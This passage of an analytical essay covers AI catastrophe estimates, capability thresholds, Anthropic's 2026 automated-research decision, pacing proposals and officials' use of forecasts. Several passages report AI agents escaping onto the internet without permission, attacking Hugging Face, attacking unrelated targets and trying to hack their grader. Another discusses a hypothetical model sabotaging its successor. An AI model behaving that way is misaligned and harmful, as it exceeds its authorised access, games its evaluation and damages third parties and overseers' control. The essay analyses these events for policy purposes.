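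A rise from 5% to 6.2% is far too small to see in a trial like Active Site's, which had 153 participants. Detecting it would usually take more than 10,000. A company would have to use a cheaper test, such as written questions about laboratory work, and leave a wide margin for error. The calculation is still useful because it shows that finding no clear effect in a trial doesn't establish that a model meets a limit this strict.

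A capability threshold can also go out of date while the model stays the same. If a new law made it much harder to order dangerous DNA, the same laboratory skill would create less risk, and the company could reasonably raise its threshold. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company first state how much risk it tolerates, then pair each level of dangerous ability with a measured strength of safeguards. For example, a model that is better at hacking would need filters that stop more of the attempts to get around them. To set these levels, the company must convert abilities and safeguards into risk, which SaferAI's models of cybercrime losses try to do. Max Tegmark's Compton constant would go further by having companies calculate the probability of losing control of AI.

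### Whether other industries would tolerate a 10% risk

The experts in the Delphi study gave most of the AI risks they considered at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider such risks intolerable (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

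A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the chance of core damage at a reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, about 200 times lower. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site is intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year, about 100 times lower. On these figures Thompson is clearly right, and a disaster that killed a million people would be far worse than either accident.

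But he compares a whole technology with single sites. The United States has about 94 reactors, and if each only just met the limit, the chance of core damage in at least one of them over five years would be nearly 5%. Most such accidents would kill nobody, but the Delphi study also counted any loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Chernobyl and Fukushima both qualify. Belarus alone put its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion, and Japan's government estimated the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion. Two such accidents in the 72 years since the first nuclear power station opened imply about a 13% chance of at least one in a typical five-year period.

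By the study's financial measure, the world's nuclear industry has therefore run at roughly the level of risk that Thompson called intolerable. Some governments found it intolerable, and Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima, but most countries with nuclear power kept it. The claim is sound if the experts mainly had mass deaths in mind, but doubtful if they were thinking of $100 billion losses. The study can't separate the two, because the experts gave one probability covering both. Aviation limits are little help here because they concern the loss of a single aircraft.

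### Anthropic's November 2026 decision

Anthropic has a threshold for automated research because AI that speeds up its own development could make every other danger arrive sooner. On 10 November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, the company told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of its filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred once and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later, it based its decision that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

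There are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. The second, which Anthropic used, has three requirements. The company must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

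Doubling here means making two years of earlier progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. This is harder to achieve than doubling each researcher's productivity.

Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026. Since the July change, the threshold no longer covers cases where AI merely prevents progress from slowing down. The reason is that steady progress doesn't suggest a runaway process, and the company admits that the idea has been hard to define. But because Anthropic redefined the threshold twice in the months before meeting it, the threshold is less of a constraint than the asteroid network's 1%.

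METR, which had staff inside Anthropic from August to October, published its own estimate five days before the decision. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate had risen 1.9-fold on Anthropic's main index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration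 over the next year.

If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution, there was about a 40% chance that the observed rate had already doubled, and people who knew the data well disagreed about whether it had. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but said that the threshold might already have been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, had concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

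Anthropic based its decision on a forecast of how fast AI would progress over the coming months. The forecast relied on a trend, an expectation about unreleased models, and a judgement about how much of the speed came from AI itself. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and 50% could have made the same decision from the same data.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for this danger because a company that waited for test scores would always be late. The scores show how fast research was going when the company built the model. But forecasts of the pace can also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

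Outsiders also cannot score Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A single dated probability, such as the chance that the measured rate will exceed two by June 2027, would reveal little and would let people check the forecast later. Anthropic's earlier record is a reason to want this. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence.

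Anthropic could continue development after meeting the threshold. Under the policy, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, try unusually ambitious security projects, and test its models more thoroughly for hidden goals. If a risk report covers models beyond the threshold and has major redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Without such evidence the promise doesn't apply, so uncertainty about competitors makes a delay less likely.

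### Amodei's waiting periods

On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed rules for every leading AI company in the United States. Companies would have to assess their risks, let outsiders test their models and allow evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

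A regulator could enforce these rules without any estimate of p(doom). To enforce the waiting period, it would need to know whether a new model was much stronger than the last and how many days had passed. A company might release many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the waiting period, so the regulator would have to add them up, as the NRC does with small changes to a reactor.

How long to wait depends on how quickly testers find faults. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would lead it to sabotage its successor, and that testers find half of such faults within 14 days and 80% within 75 days. The chance that a fault survives is 2.5% after the short wait and 1% after the long one, so the extra two months remove 1.5 percentage points. If testers found nearly everything in the first week, or nothing in three months, the extra time would barely reduce the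 risk. Companies could work this out from their own records of when testers found each serious problem.

The government's power to block training matters more to the plan than the number of days, because without it a company could go ahead whatever the tests showed.

### The case for building anyway

Several people who lead AI companies or their safety research put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25% and continue to build it. They usually argue that others would build the same technology anyway, so stopping alone would change little. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy.

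The defence holds only if rivals can build equally dangerous AI at about the same time. The company must also be safer than whoever would take its place, or make the others safer. Its caution must do more good than its work does harm by speeding up the race. And its leaving the race must not prompt rivals or governments to slow down.

An invented example shows how much the decision depends on the last premise. Suppose the risk is 25% if the company carries on. If it stops and everyone else continues, the risk rises to 27%, because the remaining companies are less careful. If its exit leads to a general slowdown, the risk falls to 15%. Stopping then increases the risk only if the chance that everyone else continues is above 83%. If two boards accept the 25% and care only about the risk, one that is 95% sure that the others would continue should carry on, and one that is 70% sure should stop.

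Some of Anthropic's conduct counts against the first and third premises. It redacted evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence could speed up other developers, which suggests it knows things its rivals don't. If so, its departure might delay the most dangerous systems by more than the defence implies. METR's figures weakly support the same conclusion, since the acceleration was greater for Anthropic's models than for all developers' models together. But METR suggested this gap might come from differences in how the companies' models perform on the tests.

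A more general problem is that every company can use the same defence. Suppose four companies are racing and the risk is 20%. If any one of them left, the risk would fall by only one percentage point, but if all four stopped, it would fall to 2%. Each could correctly conclude that its own exit would achieve little, and together they would keep 18 percentage points of avoidable risk. This is a strong argument for a binding agreement or a law, and the company leaders who backed calls to slow down in September 2026 seem to accept it. It is a weaker argument for one company stopping alone. A company that relies on the defence should therefore work hard for an agreement and support one even if it would lose its lead.

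Other critics deny that only the outcome matters. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for other people's. A company leader who agreed with Williams could stop at a 25% risk without claiming that stopping would make anyone safer.

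AI companies also have a financial motive to continue, which makes them poor judges of whether stopping would help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as an admission that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this conflict of interest. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must publish the comparison and get approval from both its board and a separate trust that helps choose the board.

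Evidence could settle more of this dispute than of the one about p(doom). Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test, and outsiders will be able to see whether other companies release their next models sooner, wait too, or ignore it. Records of how far each company trails the leader would show how soon another could replace it. A count of serious incidents per model would indicate whether the company is more careful than its rivals, and the history of its safety techniques would show how many of them competitors adopted. The delay is a poor guide to what would happen if a leading company left for good, but if rivals matched even a six-week pause, it would be harder to defend the claim that nobody would follow.

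## How officials use the forecasts they are given

Real officials may misread a probability, set it aside or never see it, unlike the minister in the earlier examples, who reads every estimate, compares it with a threshold and picks the best option. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues. In their written advice to President John F. Kennedy, they gave it "a fair chance". The general who drafted the advice expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

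### Percentages or words

Guidelines for American intelligence analysts have mostly prescribed phrases such as "likely" instead of percentages. Defenders of this practice commonly argue that a percentage looks more scientific than it is and could make leaders too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this argument in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and on a larger group of people online. Participants read invented proposals for military action and rated their support for each from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the probabilities in either words or percentages.

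| Group | Proposals | Change in average support with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, drone strike, aid to local forces | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 199 officials | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | Hostage rescue, drone strike, aid to local forces | −0.45 |

Percentages did not raise support in any group, and they made people more inclined to wait for further information. Among the 199 officials, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

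One possible reason is that people can multiply percentages. In the hostage proposal that the 199 officials read, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound and an 80% chance of getting them out alive if they were. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success, which nobody could work out from "likely" and "very likely".

But the two versions may not have described the same odds. The researchers turned "unlikely" into 35% for the chance of harming civilians, but an older review they cite found that people usually read the word as about 16%. Officials who saw percentages may therefore have opposed the raid because it looked more dangerous. The researchers reduced this problem by showing the phrases on an evenly spaced scale, though they probably didn't remove it.

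The proposal also included no estimate of what would happen to the hostages without a raid. An official who thought the captors would soon kill the hostages should be much more willing to accept a 52% chance of rescue than one who expected a negotiated release.

When Friedman and colleagues asked officials to estimate probabilities on questions about world affairs, those who answered in percentages were about 14% less accurate than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Among the better half of the forecasters, accuracy did not clearly differ between the two formats, so practice may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

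### How officials respond to the size of an effect

An official who understands a probability still has to judge how much an action would help. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would pay for hypothetical government programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they improved the final outcome or only a step towards it. The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the government's own summary, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

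A 1% increase in impact raised the average valuation by about a third of 1%. At that rate, multiplying the impact by ten only about doubles the valuation, whereas a proportional response would multiply it by ten. A minister who responded this way would value a rule that removed 5 percentage points of risk roughly twice as much as one that removed half a point.

Showing officials two similar programmes side by side raised their response to each 1% of extra impact from 0.33% to 0.59%, and converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected raised it to 0.53%. Toma and Bell accept that some of the original insensitivity could reflect what officials want, since launching any new programme may help their careers. But neither change added new facts, so confusion must explain part of it. An adviser could do the same for AI safeguards by putting two on one page with the cost per percentage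 point of risk removed.

Local officials seem to respond more strongly to effects when the comparison is easier. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American city and county employees pairs of invented programmes, with up to 15 facts about each. People were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. Favourable local politics added 8.9 points over unfavourable politics. Evidence from a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, which could have been chance. Only 0.7% of the people emailed took part, so the sample may be unusually interested in evidence.

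A large effect also led people to rate the underlying study as more trustworthy, although the researchers had varied the effect and the study's method independently. People were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. For example, a rule that cuts a risk from 1% to 0.5% reduces it by 50%, or by half a percentage point. An advocate for the rule will probably cite the 50%, but only the half-point reduction is the intervention effect that a minister can compare with the cost.

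Officials also have trouble allowing for how precise a result is. Suppose an official expects a school programme to raise enrolment by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. A study then finds a rise of 10 points. The official should raise the estimate to only 5.2 points if the study is small and has a standard error of 4, but to 8.8 points if it is large and has a standard error of 1.

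*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) used surveys at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and found that people paid too little attention to how precise results were. They also revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Researchers made these mistakes about as much as policymakers did, but policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes. An official who ignored precision could take the Active Site trial as proof that AI doesn't help beginners in the laboratory, although the trial couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled their success rate.

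Advice from a trusted person can outweigh a difference in measured effects. A World Bank presentation describes a later experiment with 156 policy professionals. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and Kc) reports that policymakers would accept a programme whose effect on enrolment was 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. This could be sensible, because a local expert may know why a programme that worked elsewhere would fail locally.

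These were all survey answers about invented choices or study results. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of studies and changed their beliefs when they saw them. When the researchers told mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send them. The mayors learned about a cheap action with a known effect and received template letters to copy. They would not have known what to do if they had learned only how many residents paid late.

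### Government forecasting platforms

Governments have also tried to give officials a steady supply of probabilities. In an early American attempt, the Pentagon planned a prediction market on events such as terrorist strikes, but dropped it in 2003 after a political outcry (OODA Loop, 2003). The market never opened, so its cancellation is not evidence of whether its forecasts would have been any good.

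The US intelligence agencies started a prediction market on their classified network in 2010, in which people bet points instead of money. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) quotes one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The office that developed it existed to do research, not to run permanent services, and no other part of government took the market over. Its funding expired in 2020.

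The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or a related forecasting project. Of these, 60% pointed to bureaucratic obstacles, 56% to a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% to doubts or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy. Some analysts may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes. The researchers inferred these obstacles from advice on how to make future platforms last. They found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the 56% mostly reflects what people close to forecasting believe about decision-makers.

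Officials had some reason to doubt claims that prediction markets and amateur forecasters were more accurate than intelligence analysts. One study found that the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, but Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so five outside analysts had to guess which probabilities the writers meant. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) re-examines the well-known claim that the best amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. When both groups' forecasts were combined in comparable ways, the advantage shrank to 10% and could have been due to chance.

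One interviewee gave a more basic reason for the lack of interest, saying that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 may be an example. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. President Barack Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". If he would have ordered the raid even at 40%, it didn't matter to his decision which estimate was right.

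A public platform lasted longer. It began at Georgetown University as Foretell, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and passed in 2024 to RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. In May 2025, RAND aimed to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The platform was still settling questions on 1 July 2026 but has since closed. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts, but no reason for the closure.

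Such forecasts can be hard to use. One of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's last questions, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), asked about attacks on essential services in any of 19 large countries before July 2026. The final forecast was 4%, and no such attack occurred. Someone in charge of a power grid could learn from this that an attack was unlikely in the last days of the period. But to decide whether to buy backup equipment or staff training, that person would need to know how much each would reduce the damage, which the question didn't cover.

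Britain's government launched its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies (The Economist, *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, 2021). By early 2023 it involved about 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023). In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a company to supply and run a crowd forecasting platform. James Newport, a former Treasury official, wrote in 2026 that the UK had closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar, but he didn't say why.

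### The 2026 dispute over the value of forecasting

Newport was joining an argument among forecasters about whether their work was worth its cost. Marcus Abramovitch, the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, wanted donors in the effective altruism movement to stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. He saw no decisions that were demonstrably better as a result, whereas charities that prevent malaria can point to lives they have saved.

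Abramovitch notes that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so he is arguing against his own interest. Readers can check his spending estimate against published grants, but his claim about results is harder to check because it covers only publicly reported results. His comparison with malaria charities also sets a high standard, which a national statistics office would struggle to meet. Still, after that much spending, it is reasonable to ask the recipients for evidence.

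Newport worked on several policy areas at the Treasury and led the team handling its economic response to the war in Ukraine. In his experience, if advice to a minister includes a raw percentage, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. He thinks numbers are mainly useful earlier, when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Vague words such as "likely" would have hidden the disagreement.

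This is first-hand testimony about how advice reaches ministers, though it comes from one person in one government. Newport also has an interest in the remedy, because he now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which holds workshops for officials. He complains that funders prefer platforms and research to that kind of work. His point about disagreement is still persuasive, provided that people compare the right numbers. The two members of parliament who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% disagreed about what the testing rule would do, and they would have missed this if they had compared only their risk figures.

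Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute's work had informed AI companies' scaling policies (their safety frameworks) and that it had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, although the institute has shown them to its funders. The public evidence is mainly citations in prominent reports and one funder's call for better AI tests.

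Rosenberg's job depends on people believing that forecasting is useful, as Abramovitch pointed out, and outsiders can't check the private cases. The companies' published policies don't show whether forecasts had an effect, because a forecast could have affected where a company set a capability threshold without appearing in the text. A commenter doubted that the institute had made any difference, arguing that the companies would have behaved the same way without it, but that is also a guess. Rosenberg admitted that the effect of forecasting was far from what he had long hoped for, and that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. These admissions are easier to believe because they go against his interest.

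He also said that conditional policy forecasts, such as how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, are often the most helpful to decision-makers. The institute specialises in such forecasts, so this claim also suits its interests. But a second-hand account from government gives it some support. IFP quotes the forecaster Michael Story, who recalled Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, saying that some of the most useful material he received during the Covid-19 pandemic was explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. These explanations helped people think about their options and the likely consequences. A conditional forecast that includes its reasoning is closer to such an explanation than a headline probability is.

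Rosenberg expects AI to make forecasts over 100 times cheaper, letting officials ask about the exact choice they face and include confidential documents. This would remove one cause of irrelevant forecasts. But according to Newport, people who build such tools keep finding that officials don't know which questions to ask. Cheaper forecasts therefore won't help much until somebody lists the options officials have.

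Another participant suggested pooling the private cases and making rough estimates of their value. Suppose an organisation spends $1 billion a year, and forecasts inform 2% of that spending and make it 5% more effective. The forecasts are then worth about $1 million a year. Both percentages would be hard to estimate, but a funder could at least ask for them.

### Unused forecasts and cited ones

A forecast can be worth having even if it doesn't change the decision. In the earlier example, a study that could tell a 1% risk from a 9% risk was worth 0.25 units to the minister, although half the time it would only confirm the testing rule. Someone looking back at one of those cases would conclude that the study had achieved nothing. Astronomers calculated impact probabilities for many asteroids before 2024 YR4 passed 1% and led to a formal warning. Most of the earlier figures changed no decision,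 but they came from the same routine work that produced the warning.

A forecast that officials ignore is not necessarily a poor one. The American intelligence community's prediction market lost its funding partly because no office had the job of running it, and greater accuracy would not have changed that. Officials can also be right to ignore an accurate forecast, if every plausible probability would lead them to the same choice.

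Citations are weak evidence of influence for a different reason. A civil servant who has already decided to recommend outside testing may quote a survey that puts the risk of extinction at 5% because it strengthens the case. If the survey had found 0.5%, the civil servant might have left it out and made the same recommendation. A forecast can also change a decision without anyone citing it, and Rosenberg says this has happened.

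Governments could collect better evidence than either. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a new US forecasting programme, includes a review of how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened next. Such a review would be more convincing if officials wrote down their preferred option before seeing a forecast, and if their agency withheld forecasts from a random half of its routine decisions. If officials switched options in 30 of 100 cases with a forecast and in 10 of 100 without one, the forecasts would have changed about 20 decisions. The agency would still have to find out whether the changes were improvements. The Forecasting Research Institute could run the same test with its confidential clients and publish only the counts.

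## Public warnings and the events of September 2026

An agency can test the effect of a private forecast by withholding it from half of its decisions, but nobody can do that with a public warning. Any claim that Hubinger's 10% figure influenced events therefore has to rest on what happened before and after he posted it on 8 September 2026. The timing alone makes the claim look strong, because within four days the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all endorsed a slower pace of AI development.

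### From the July letter to the October task force

On 28 July, six weeks before the headline probability appeared, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies publicly called for a slowdown. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a similar call the same month, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026).

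That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). OpenAI rewrote its safety rules afterwards. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed pausing some development over safety concerns and resuming it with new safeguards.

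Coxon resigned on 8 September. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call the safety work fake. Stanciuc dates Hubinger's reply to 9 September, but Ali (2026) had quoted it by 04:24 UTC that day, which was still the evening of 8 September in California.

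On 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger. Other legislators soon pressed House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction at 7 p.m.

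President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Force |
|---|---|---|
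| June | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic take two models offline | Binding order |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their letter | Statement |
| By early September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work, then resume | Companies' own decisions, already carried out |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger gives his figure | One man's decision and two statements |
| 9 September | Sanders calls for a meeting of senators | Statement |
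| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to outside evaluators | Voluntary promise by one company |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis back a slower pace | Statements |
| 14 September | Trump's "hoax" remark | Statement |
| 4 October | Trump announces a task force | Sets up a body, but no rule for companies |

The only binding government order in the table came three months before Hubinger's post. The firmest action after the post was Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic kept the promise in October by giving six people from METR this access. But METR already had staff inside the company in August, so the promise may have extended an existing arrangement.

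Altman made a potentially more expensive decision. In an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI may also have other reasons for the delay, and it could still sell shares next year.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, doubted that any of the promises were serious. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the campaign would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. It was a fair test, and Anthropic has since partly met it with its six-week training delay.

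### Whether the number made the difference

A figure of about 10% does not seem enough to explain this response, because public warnings about extinction had been appearing for years. AI Impacts published researchers' extinction estimates from surveys in 2022 and 2023. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei gave his 25% estimate a year before Hubinger's post. Scribner notes that Hinton repeated his estimate of 10% to 20% on CNN on 12 August 2026, less than four weeks before the post.

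Hinton had left Google by then, but Hubinger was still in charge of the work he was describing, and he said his employer had no plan for the hardest part of it. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, argues that this endorsement from inside the company mattered most. This is reasonable, because people usually give more weight to a statement that could embarrass the speaker's employer. Harford finds it unclear why this post drew such a strong reaction and suggests the Hugging Face attack had prepared people for it. Congressional elections were also less than two months away, and data centres had become unpopular.

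Coxon's post spread the furthest. In the passages that reporters quoted, he wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous, but he gave no percentage.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the best evidence about what moved a decision-maker. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, and neither depends on a probability of extinction. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

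He also explains that he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Now he believes that a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can see what goes wrong in current models. In the terms of the earlier examples, Amodei had long accepted a high p and had raised his estimate of r, the fraction of the risk that a slowdown would remove. He also allows for an added risk, since he thinks American companies should slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

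Amodei's published reasons may not be his only ones. Berkowitz suggests that the companies wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms they had not chosen, and the threat of one grew after 8 September. Hubinger's figure could have added to that threat without appearing in Amodei's argument. Scribner describes Sanders's call for a meeting as a response to the researchers' warnings. This is the most direct reported link between the figure and a politician, but the warnings also included Coxon's post.

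The number was easy to repeat. Ali passed it on within hours, and Scribner reported that researchers had put the odds in double digits. A reporter can fit "10%" into a headline but needs a paragraph to explain Coxon's complaint about competitive pressure. Even without Hubinger's estimate, though, reporters would have had an Anthropic manager's warning that "AI could kill all humans."

The figure probably made the response earlier and louder, but Coxon's resignation, the incidents and the July letter would probably have led to a similar call within weeks or months even without the figure.

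### What Americans already believed

Many Americans worried about extinction well before September. Pollsters asked different questions, so the shares below do not form a trend.

| When | Pollster | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
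| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

The first row comes from YouGov's survey of 20,810 adults and the second from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The fall from 53% to 27% in eight months more likely reflects differences in wording than a change of mind. Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because someone can be very concerned about an event they consider unlikely. The 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore can't show how much Hubinger or Coxon changed anyone's estimate.

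Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans for a probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. For someone near that median, an estimate of "above 10% within the next decade" would mainly have been new information about the timing of the risk.

Far fewer people treated the danger as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, and they made up over nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly must therefore have been worried about something else, such as jobs.

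If the events of September changed public opinion in a way that matters to legislators, the change should show up in answers to The Argument's question about top issues. The Argument could ask that question again with the same wording and compare the answers.

### Experiments on arguments and headlines

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of an anonymous survey that attendees took before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

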